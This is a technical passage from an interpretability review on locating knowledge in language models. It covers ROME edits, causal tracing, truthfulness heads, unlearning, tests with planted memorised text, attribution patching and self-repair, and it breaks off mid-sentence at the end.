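The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites a fact in one MLP layer. It treats the down projection $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different openings. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", and ROME finds it by gradient descent. The new matrix is

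$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ is a matrix of how the neurons' activations vary together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the layer now responds to the Space Needle with the new value, and $C^{-1}$ limits the effect on other keys. In terms of neurons, ROME adds some multiple of a single vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, to every output vector in the layer.

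Meng and colleagues used average tracing effects to choose which layers to edit. But they conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of them would not show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared the two methods fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly and used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, in nine different layers in turn. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

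$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

They measured a layer's tracing effect by restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers and calculating how much of the lost probability came back, using the token position where the effect was largest.

If tracing found where a fact was stored, and edits worked best there, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

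These figures overstate the case somewhat, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance comes from the last layer's poor results, which leaves little for tracing to explain. A fairer test is whether the model also gives the new answer to reworded prompts. On that test, the layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variance, but adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

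Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. In the closest variant, Fact Forcing, the model receives the noisy version of the subject and the edit trains it to give the correct answer. They also replaced ROME with fine-tuning (ordinary further training) of one or five layers. The table shows the share of variance explained in some of these tests.

| Task and editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
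|---|---|---|
| New answer, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New answer on reworded prompts, ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Making the correct answer less likely, ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fact Forcing, ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tuning one layer | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing was clearly related to edit success only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. In that case, the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance in edit success, but it added only about three percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained. Always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

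Hase and colleagues tested whether each fact is spread so widely that an edit to any layer hits part of it. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points. Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing measures where the model's activations carry information about the answer, and a good place to change the answer may be elsewhere, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong.

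*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another way an edit could work at a place that does not hold the fact. Two neurons are enough to show the argument. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 0 on "The Colosseum is in", but its output vector is zero, so the difference never reaches later layers. Neuron 2 has an output vector that promotes "Paris", but its activation is 0 on both prompts. Patching both neurons from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt gives activations of (2, 0) and does not change the answer. Patching only along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives (1, 1), which activates neuron 2 and pushes the model towards "Paris", although neither neuron affected the answer on either original prompt.

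In a real MLP layer, a combination of neurons whose output vectors cancel can take the place of neuron 1. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like ROME's, and they propose that this explains the results in GPT-J. Their result shows that ROME can succeed even when the fact isn't stored in the edited layer, but not how often ROME edits work this way.

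### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch tested the argument on a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model. It has 32 layers, each with 32 parallel attention units called heads, or 1,024 heads in total. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers.

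They first replicated an earlier method, inference-time intervention. For every head, they trained a probe to tell truthful from untruthful answers from the head's output, and they selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, they computed the difference between its average output on truthful answers and its average output on untruthful ones, and added a multiple of that difference to the head's output while the model wrote its reply. Language models trained as judges rated the replies for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score was the product of the two ratings, so that a model couldn't score well by saying nothing.

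These simple edits worked much better on the 16 selected heads than on 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), where they often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads, because it includes the comparison with other locations that many studies leave out.

But the comparison favoured the selected heads. The same activations determined which heads the probes picked and what the edits added, so a head with an inaccurate probe was also likely to get a noisy edit. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They turned the true and false answers into pairs and trained the edits to make the true answer in each pair more likely relative to the false one. In a layer with a set $S$ of chosen heads, the edit adds

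$$\Delta r = (a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the fixed matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream, and $a$ and the $b_h$ are trained vectors.

For comparison, they trained the model with the same objective but didn't restrict the changes to particular heads. They call this tuning the full model, though it changed only the output matrices of the attention blocks. Optimised edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as this, and in many cases so did optimised edits at 16 random heads. These same random heads had looked very unpromising with the simple edits.

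Editing sixteen heads might give the training enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. Five of these edits worked as well as tuning the full model, though none of the five heads had a highly accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well. The other 19 edits fell short, so the choice of head matters, but the probes did not identify the heads that worked.

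Each single-head edit could use information from the other 31 heads in its layer. Only $b_h$ belongs to the chosen head. The vector $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each token, takes input from all 32 heads and has 4,096 entries, bringing the total to 4,224 trained numbers per edit. A stricter test would restrict $a$ as well. Even so, the experiment shows that an edit at a head that probing would never have selected can make a model more truthful.

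The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers and not on the text it generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it generates, but they do not consider this rigorous evidence of location either.

### Trained edits and ablation

Both studies trained their successful edits, and training can add information that was not at the location before. ROME's value vector makes the model output "Paris" because gradient descent optimized it to do so. Wang and Veitch's edits were trained on 6,560 pairs of answers. The success of such an edit shows that later layers respond to the edited component's output, which is true of many components because every block adds its output to the same residual stream.

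Neither ablation nor a successful trained edit is enough to establish where a concept is stored. If setting some neurons to zero makes the model lose "Seattle" but leaves its other abilities intact, the model was probably relying on something those neurons provided. This supports the claim that the model uses those neurons, while a successful trained edit shows only that the behaviour can be changed at the edited location.

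Inference-time intervention falls between the two, because it adds a direction computed from the head's own outputs. Wang and Veitch attribute its better results at the selected heads to poor edits at other heads. But the selected heads may really carry a direction related to truthfulness that later layers can use, and the optimised edits may have hidden the difference by supplying such a direction to every head. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because how noisy the simple edits are also depends on the probes' accuracy.

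Hase and colleagues also tried locating facts by ablation, setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much the correct answer's probability fell. This predicted edit success no better than causal tracing did. Researchers therefore cannot confirm an ablation result by showing that a trained edit works in the same place, although this is not evidence against ablation as a measure of what the model uses.

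The difference matters even when the aim is to remove information. Training a model to stop giving an answer may teach it to suppress the answer without much changing the weights behind it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular information, barely changed the weight vectors that encoded hundreds of concepts in two open models. Directly ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to extract it.

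### The same question for neurons

Hase and colleagues edited layers, and Wang and Veitch edited attention heads, so neither study shows that inferring a concept's location from a successful edit fails for individual neurons. An edit to a whole layer changes thousands of output vectors, so it might override a fact that only a few neurons in another layer store. An edit to a few neurons is less able to do this, although Pan and colleagues' edits to about 20 random neurons per fact still worked every time on Llama 3.

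Lee, Hwang and colleagues came closer to repeating the test on neurons in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B to forget a tenth of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors while keeping the rest. Training could change only 10% of the neurons' output vectors, which were chosen either at random or by one of three methods. The score they used is higher when a model forgets more of the target material for a given loss of other knowledge. Random choice scored higher than all three methods on both models. It scored 0.529 on Llama, where the methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, and 0.582 on OLMo, where they scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

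The methods might have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the information would go. They trained a model on the material it was to keep, then trained only a random 10% of the output vectors on the material it would later have to forget. Finally, they made the model unlearn this material by changing either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

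Knowing the true location made no clear difference. All 16 comparisons, across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, had p-values above 0.3. With one of the methods on Llama, for example, the true location scored 0.619 and the other vectors 0.625. With only five runs per condition, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, but the average gap on this score was never more than 0.018.

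Lee and colleagues also trained the output vectors to bring each layer's MLP output close to that of the model that had never seen the material. Vectors outside the true location could do this about as well as those inside it. This suggests that editing the wrong neurons can work because their output vectors can learn to offset what the original neurons still add to the residual stream.

This extends the objection to neurons, but only to large groups of them. Ten per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is about 46,000, whereas Dai and colleagues found about four per fact. The unlearning also used training, so the results do not show that ablating 46,000 random neurons would work as well as ablating the right ones.

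### Edits that survive rewording and retraining

Location seems to matter more when researchers check whether an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed the sports that three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They fine-tuned different sets of components, each with the same number of weights. One set was the MLP layers that seemed to look up an athlete's sport, identified as the layers where probes for the sport rapidly became more accurate. They chose other sets by causal tracing or at random.

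Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than the other edits did. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered only about 20% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. On a second dataset of general facts, retraining recovered almost nothing after any of the edits, so that test could not distinguish between the locations.

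Tracing can also sometimes help choose which layers to edit. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tried to remove the identities of specific people from models that process images and text. Training only the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects removed much of the target information and preserved other knowledge. Training random layers or those with the weakest effects removed the target only when other knowledge collapsed too. Attention blocks also had a strong tracing effect, but training them removed hardly any of the target information.

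In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested the durability of unlearning in models where they knew which weights held the information. They trained invented personal details into randomly chosen individual weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then applied three existing unlearning methods. They measured precision as the estimated probability that a weight holding the details would show more sign of the unlearning than a weight that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The most effective method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model's answers almost as well as unlearning restricted to the correct weights, but its precision was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the restricted version.

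They then fine-tuned the models on other personal details and prompted them up to 200 times for each person the models were supposed to have forgotten. Fewer email addresses resurfaced when the unlearning had targeted the correct weights than with any of the three existing methods. SimNPO did equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The advantage of targeting the correct weights therefore depended on the type of information, and the experiment tested scattered weights, not whole neurons.

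## Memorised text planted in known weights

Training adjusts all of an ordinary model's weights together on an enormous amount of text and leaves no record of which ones came to store a given sentence. Attribution results for such a model therefore can't be checked against known locations. Comparing one attribution method's top neurons with another's doesn't solve this because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, it measures only whether the two methods agree, and both may be wrong. The concept vectors in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* are open to a similar doubt because researchers had to locate them in a finished model first.

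When researchers plant information in chosen weights, they can check whether an attribution method finds those weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used planted information to test attribution methods directly in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, before Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues used it to study unlearning. They studied passages that a model can reproduce almost word for word, rather than facts, which a model should be able to express in many wordings.

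### Recovering planted neurons

The first of Chang and colleagues' two tests, INJ, uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they could not have memorised the sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could recite the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, 0.1% is about 307 neurons.

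Each attribution method then ranked the neurons in every layer and selected the top few. Its score is recall, the share of the planted neurons that it selected. When a method selects as many neurons as were planted, a recall of 30% also means that 70% of the selected neurons were not planted.

The study compared five methods. Zero-Out ablates one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the passage. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, ignoring which tokens that vector promotes. Integrated gradients (IG) scales each layer's neurons together up from zero. Slimming and Hard Concrete, adapted from work on shrinking networks, train a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while the model still recites the passage.

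These are the recall scores, in per cent, when 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and each method named 0.1%:

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| IG | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
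| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five methods did far better than chance here, but only the trained masks found around half the planted neurons in most of the models. IG did well in the smallest model and poorly in the larger ones. With 1% of neurons planted, its recall in GPT-2 XL was 4.3%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

The masks were also much faster. Scoring one passage in Pythia 6.9B took about a minute with Hard Concrete and 12 seconds with Slimming, but 43 minutes with IG and 8.5 hours with Zero-Out, which is why the table has a gap.

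Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they account for many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron individually. This is true of Zero-Out, but less true of IG, which changes all the neurons in a layer together. IG can still miss neurons that have backups in other layers, and such backups are likely here because INJ spreads each sentence across every layer.

A method can have low recall without making a mistake. If a planted neuron is nearly inactive throughout the sentence, changing its output vector has almost no effect, so the neuron counts as a correct answer but does little to help the model recite the sentence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that all the planted weights contribute. They partly address this by planting in fewer neurons, which leaves less room for unused ones, and recall rose.

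Neurons outside the key raise the opposite problem. The sentence about the Gamma variant also contains ordinary words and grammar, which the model predicts with neurons it already had. An attribution method that ranks those neurons highly may have correctly identified neurons the model uses, but INJ counts them as errors because they do not store the new sentence. INJ therefore tests how well the methods find where information is stored, while most of them measure what the model uses.

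### Deleting passages the model already knew

The second test, DEL, uses passages that models memorised during their original training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of the two larger Pythia models, whose training text is public. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model had to reproduce the next 48 almost exactly. For GPT-2 XL, they searched by hand and found 105 passages, including poems, speeches, software licences and the digits of pi.

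No one knows which neurons store these passages, so Chang and colleagues tested the methods by ablation. They set the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest to zero, then measured how many tokens of the target passage the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this for all the other memorised passages, which a precise method should leave intact. They chose ablation over editing because Hase and colleagues had found that an edit trained by gradient descent can succeed in the wrong place.

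The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points after ablating 0.5% of neurons. Accuracy was above 99% beforehand.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| IG | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
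| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row is a matched random control, which Dai and colleagues' suppression experiment lacked. Removing the same number of random neurons has almost no effect, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed. This is good evidence that the models use the located neurons to recite the passages.

IG harmed the other passages least, but it also erased less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods at similar levels of forgetting. Compared this way, neither IG nor Hard Concrete is clearly more precise. On Pythia 6.9B, ablating Hard Concrete's top 0.1% of neurons took 29.2 points off the target and 3.8 off the other passages, close to IG's result with five times as many neurons. On Pythia 2.8B, the same comparison favours IG. The target lost about 30 points with both methods, but the other passages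 lost 2.1 points with IG and 3.7 with Hard Concrete.

Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron alone. On GPT-2 XL, however, removing its top-ranked neurons together did less damage than removing the neurons selected using the masks. Effects measured one neuron at a time are therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing a group, which matters when neurons can compensate for each other.

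The memorised passages also depended on many layers. In GPT-2 XL, ablating about 300 of IG's top neurons spread over 47 layers erased more of the target passage than ablating the same number in any single layer except layer 1, where ablation also badly damaged the other passages.

### Neurons shared between related passages

Removing the neurons for one passage can damage similar passages, which the average damage to other passages doesn't show. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete identified for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also identified a small set of neurons for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

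Even the best methods did not find neurons specific to a single passage. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may fail to separate the neurons for related passages, or that the model may use shared neurons for them. Neither DEL nor INJ can distinguish these explanations, because the true locations in DEL are unknown and each copy of the model in INJ contains only one planted sentence. A direct test would plant several related passages in separate sets of neurons in one model, then check whether a method separates them.

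### How far planted text resembles learned text

Chang and colleagues report that INJ and DEL rank the five methods in the same order. If so, a test with planted text would predict which methods work on naturally memorised text. Their scores support this for the trained masks, which mostly beat IG by a wide margin on both tests. The support is weaker for Activations, which came last on DEL in all three models but beat IG on INJ in both larger Pythia models when the text was planted in 0.1% of neurons. Activations was also one of three methods that did worse than random choice in the unlearning experiments of Lee and colleagues, who did not test the masks.

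INJ also leaves out attention, which natural memorisation seems to use, because it plants text only in MLP output vectors, with equal probability in every layer. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites earlier work that found that an attention head in the lower layers is strongly associated with memorised text, and that disabling attention blocks in the highest layers reduced recitation. It also describes how certain tokens in the prompt trigger later parts of a passage, while the model fills the gaps by ordinary language prediction. On this account, a memorised paragraph has no single storage place separate from the model's general abilities.

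In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether the kind of text matters. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus 100 items that appeared 128 times each. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and stories with strings of random tokens attached in the other. They then used IG and a pruning method to locate the neurons responsible, and removed them.

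IG worked very well on the random strings but less well on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories harmed the model's predictions on new text more than removing random strings did. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model memorises natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent tends to reuse existing features instead of storing the text separately.

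INJ's sentences are natural English, but training changes only the chosen output vectors, so the sentences are stored separately and should be easier to locate than text learned in pretraining. However, the neurons are chosen at random, and some are inactive ones that ordinary training might never have used, which lowers recall. Because these differences have opposite effects, a recall of 50% on INJ doesn't predict any particular accuracy on natural text. The advantage of trained masks over IG is safer to generalise, because it also appears in DEL.

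Boglioni and colleagues made planting more like ordinary training by mixing invented personal details with general text. The general text updated every weight, while the details updated only the weights assigned to them. Planting this way required more weights. The models memorised the details reliably when each group of about 200 people had 5% of the eligible weights, but not when it had 1% or 2%.

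Two of the unlearning methods tested, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, choose whole layers or modules to edit, and both had a precision of about 0.5, which is chance. The even scattering of the planted weights explains only part of this result. It left nearly every module with the same share of them, so choosing the right module was impossible, but the methods were also no more precise within the modules they edited.

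### Models trained to keep content in chosen neurons

Other researchers have tried to control where a model stores information as it trains. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which masks gradients so that selected training data updates only a chosen part of the network. It is usually used to remove information from a model, but it also produces models in which the location of some content is at least partly known.

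In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 2,048 neurons and one of 32 attention heads for Spanish. Spanish text updated only these reserved parts. They set the same parts to zero when training on text labelled as English, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero permanently to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish.

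They also left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that it could update any weight. Judging by the size of the gradients, it still mostly updated the reserved parts. Such a model is a more natural test for attribution methods than INJ, because ordinary training put the information in a known place. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though these are all very small models.

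In a larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues confined knowledge of biology to reserved parts of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed those parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to return to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount, which suggests that little usable biology remained outside the reserved parts. A model that had unlearned biology after training, through a method called RMU, needed only 13 million tokens.

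Confining memorised text to chosen neurons can fail. When Ghosal and colleagues trained one set of neurons on repeated stories and another on all other text, the model learned more slowly, and removing the first set damaged its general ability. The two sets had come to depend on each other because both were active during training, even though each learned from different text. Shilov and colleagues may have prevented this by switching off the reserved neurons on other text.

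MemSinks, an alternative from Ghosal and colleagues, trains 70% of the MLP neurons on every passage. Each passage also activates its own fixed selection from the remaining 30%, the "sinks", which therefore accumulate what is particular to that passage. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the model's loss on repeated passages and its loss on new ones, without harming its general predictions. But some of the memorised text may have remained in the shared neurons, so the sinks would be an incomplete list of the correct neurons, and an attribution method that pointed to a shared neuron could be right.

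*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to knowledge that a model already has. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, while training on general text updates the original experts with the removable ones switched off. The old copy of the hazardous knowledge is meant to decay as the new one forms. If the decay were incomplete, some of that knowledge would remain outside the removable experts, making the model a less reliable answer key.

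### Models with a built-in circuit

A planted passage tests whether a method can find stored information, but testing whether it can find a computation requires a model with a known circuit. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into a transformer that runs it, so the correct components are known from the start. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that the resulting weights are too unlike those of trained models for a fair evaluation. It instead trains transformers to implement a chosen circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained models, then uses them to measure how accurately automatic methods recover the circuit.

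Planting memorised text in known weights reduces the problem of realism but may not remove it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a continuing concern that results on synthetic models may not carry over to naturally trained ones. It also reports that, on a well-studied task in a natural model, different combinations of method and metric find different parts of the known circuit, and none finds all of it. Earlier interpretability work identified that circuit, so it is a less reliable answer key than a circuit that researchers built in.

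## Attribution patching and the neurons it misses

Testing neurons one at a time is too slow for large models, as Chang and colleagues' running times show. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a linear approximation to patching that is much faster.

### The estimate and its cost

When patching replaces a neuron's activation $n$ with its value $n'$ on a contrasting prompt, Taylor's theorem gives the change in the output measure $F$ as

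$$F(n) - F(n') = (n-n')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n} - \frac{1}{2}(n-n')^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial n^2}\bigg|_{\xi}$$

for some value $\xi$ between $n'$ and $n$. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the second. Its error therefore grows with the curvature of $F$ and with the square of the change in activation. One neuron usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so the estimate should suit neurons better than whole layers.

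Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in the Google DeepMind study *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. This total counts each neuron separately at each position. Exact patching needs a forward pass for each, while attribution patching needs two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so exact patching takes nearly 700 million times as much computation as attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same approximation to the connections between components.

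Kramár and colleagues rank the neurons by the absolute value of their estimated scores, then patch only the top ones exactly. Exact patching shows which of those neurons scored too high, but it can't catch neurons that scored too low to be selected. The researchers found two common causes of such misses.

### Saturated attention

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token the current one can attend to. The dot products of the query with the keys are the attention scores. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors.

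Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 8 higher than the second's. The first token's weight is then $1/(1+e^{-8})$, or about 0.9997. Replacing its key with the one from the contrasting prompt would make the two scores equal and lower the weight to 0.5. If $F$ rises by 2 for each unit of weight on the first token, this patch lowers $F$ by about 1.0.

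But the softmax is almost flat at a weight of 0.9997, with a slope of about 0.00034. Attribution patching multiplies the change in score by this slope and by the effect on $F$, which gives 8 × 0.00034 × 2, or about 0.005, an estimate nearly 190 times too small.

To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

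$$s = \sum_k (w_k - w'_k)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_k},$$

where $w_k$ and $w'_k$ are the attention weights before and after the patch. In the example this gives (0.9997 − 0.5) × 2, which matches the exact answer of 1.0. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The correction changes only the scores of queries and keys. A neuron in an earlier layer might affect the answer by altering a key, but its gradient still passes through the flat part of the softmax, so its score can still be far too low.

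### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A neuron can raise the logit of the right answer directly while causing a later layer to lower it. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If $s_\ell$ is the neuron's score with layer $\ell$ dropped, the new score is

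$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |s_\ell|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, while dropping any of the 34 remaining layers leaves the faulty 0.01. The new score is (1.0 + 34 × 0.01)/35, or 0.038. This is still well below the true 0.1, but it is nearly four times the old score and may rank the neuron high enough for someone to patch it exactly.

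Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the misses. For the three worst-ranked neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B, they divided the direct effect by the total effect. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

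### A bound on what the ranking missed

Even with both corrections, a neuron with a large effect could still be missing from the top of the ranking. To put an upper bound on such an effect, Kramár and colleagues patch many random subsets of neurons, each containing perhaps 1% or 3% of the total. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the neuron's own effect.

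They then choose a threshold $\theta$ and test the hypothesis that a neuron's effect is at least that large. If they can reject this for every neuron outside the top 1,024, they have evidence that the ranking missed no neuron with an effect above $\theta$. They report the smallest threshold that passes at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. Sampling more subsets at random generally tightens the bound.

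The procedure assumes that the neurons' effects are roughly additive. If they interact in pairs, the estimate for each neuron is off by the sum of its interactions times the fraction of neurons in each subset, which is one reason to keep the subsets small. The bound also applies only to the effect of patching a neuron alone. Two redundant neurons, as in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, each have an individual effect of zero, so the ranking can miss both even when the bound holds.

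### Results on Pythia neurons

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The first test used a pair of prompts, one asking for Barcelona's country and the other for Beijing's. The second used a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text. The third used 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an", as in "Can you pick up a pear for me?" The researchers counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the neurons with the largest true effects, including the passes used for exact checks.

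Attribution patching was the most efficient starting point in all three settings, ahead of patching neurons in random order, in random subsets or in fixed blocks. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages than on the city prompts. On the city prompts, much of the compute needed to find every important neuron was due to a few that attribution patching ranked badly, and GradDrop raised the ranking of the worst of these. Those few neurons mattered much less when the goal was to find 90% of the important ones.

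GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many prompt pairs, and the corrected version for a single pair. They compared rankings and did not test how close the scores came to the true effects. These results give little support to a study that treats the scores as measured effects and skips the exact checks.

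### Self-repair

Kramár and colleagues judged every method against exact patching, but exact patching can also miss a component that matters, because later parts of the model can make up for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

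They replaced the output of one attention block with its output on other prompts, then measured how every later block's direct effect on the top answer changed. For most prompts and layers, removing a block did less damage than the loss of its direct effect, though it should do at least as much because later layers may also depend on the block. In one case, after they removed the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the model's top answer, pushed it down less when an earlier block had stopped promoting it.

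In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain this robustness.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits that look identical under ablation. In the first, a later component always cancels what an earlier one adds, so the earlier one has no effect on the output even in normal use. In the second, the earlier component supplies the answer, and a backup takes over only if that component is removed. Removing the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both circuits, even though it produced the answer in the second. An exact single-neuron test therefore correctly measures what would happen without the neuron, but it can greatly understate what the neuron contributed to the normal run.

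Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a helpful head even raised the logit.

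Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If removing a head changes this factor to $S'$, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

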